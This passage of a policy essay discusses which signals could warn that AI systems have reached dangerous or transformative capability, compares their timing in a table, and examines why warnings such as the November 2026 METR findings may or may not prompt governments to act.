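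Economic indicators such as unemployment and productivity measure what actually happens, so harnesses and leaked test questions don't affect them, but they are slow. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Toner adds that some people who have thought hard about this expect transformations that may not appear in economic statistics.

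| Signal | Timing compared with the example bar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy in AI research | Probably much sooner | May pass unnoticed |
| Parity in AI research | Probably sooner | Requires estimating progress without people |
| Specific dangerous capabilities | Often sooner | Each needs its own test, and the list may be incomplete |
| Levels of AGI | Sooner at low levels, later at the highest | Wide gaps between levels |
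| Economic indicators | Mostly later | Depend on adoption and miss sudden harm |
| Self-sufficient AI | Later | Too late for most responses |

A rule about unemployment benefits can use a late but reliable signal, because the government can pay people after they lose their jobs. A rule about weapons or self-improving AI needs one of the earlier signals, even though those will produce more false alarms.

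### Whether a warning leads to action

In November 2026, Anthropic's prospectus and METR's findings together came close to a real alarm about AI research. *Iron Makes Iron* describes the reaction. Some prominent people in AI safety wrote that the findings made them feel physically ill. Others, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the findings lacked rigour, partly because of Anthropic's redactions, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

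Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report. On 17 November, the company was still due to list its shares that week, with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Two weeks is too short to judge the political effect. But the finding that frightened some readers could also make the company more attractive to investors, and a test showing that a system had met the example bar would probably have both effects too.

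Past attacks on infrastructure suggest that people react more to visible disruption than to technical importance. A successful AGI test would be technically important but nearly invisible, so it might prompt little reaction. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

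Even enormous harm doesn't guarantee that governments will prepare for the next disaster. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases.

Ben Norman reviewed cases from Three Mile Island to COVID-19 and found five conditions that tend to be in place when a shock leads to an international agreement: capable institutions already exist, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political incentives align, and somebody has a solution ready. An alarm based on a test makes the cause clear, and a trigger written in advance can provide the institution and the solution. Neither can create the cross-border harm or do much to align the incentives of governments that each want the most capable AI.

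The form of the signal also seems to matter. Rachit Dubey's experiments on climate data found that people reset their idea of what is normal every few years, so gradual change doesn't alarm them. People perceived more urgency in a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter than in a temperature curve. This favours a threshold with a yes-or-no answer over a score that rises slightly with every model, even though the score contains more information. Graded alarms can keep some of this advantage if it is clear whether each level has been reached and each level triggers a different response.

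Waiting for better evidence may also raise the standard of evidence needed, because responding later can do more damage. By the time a system meets a demanding bar, hospitals and banks may depend on it, and its developer may be one of the most valuable companies in the world. If this makes a false alarm ten times as damaging while the damage from a miss stays the same, the probability needed to justify a response rises from 5% to 33%.
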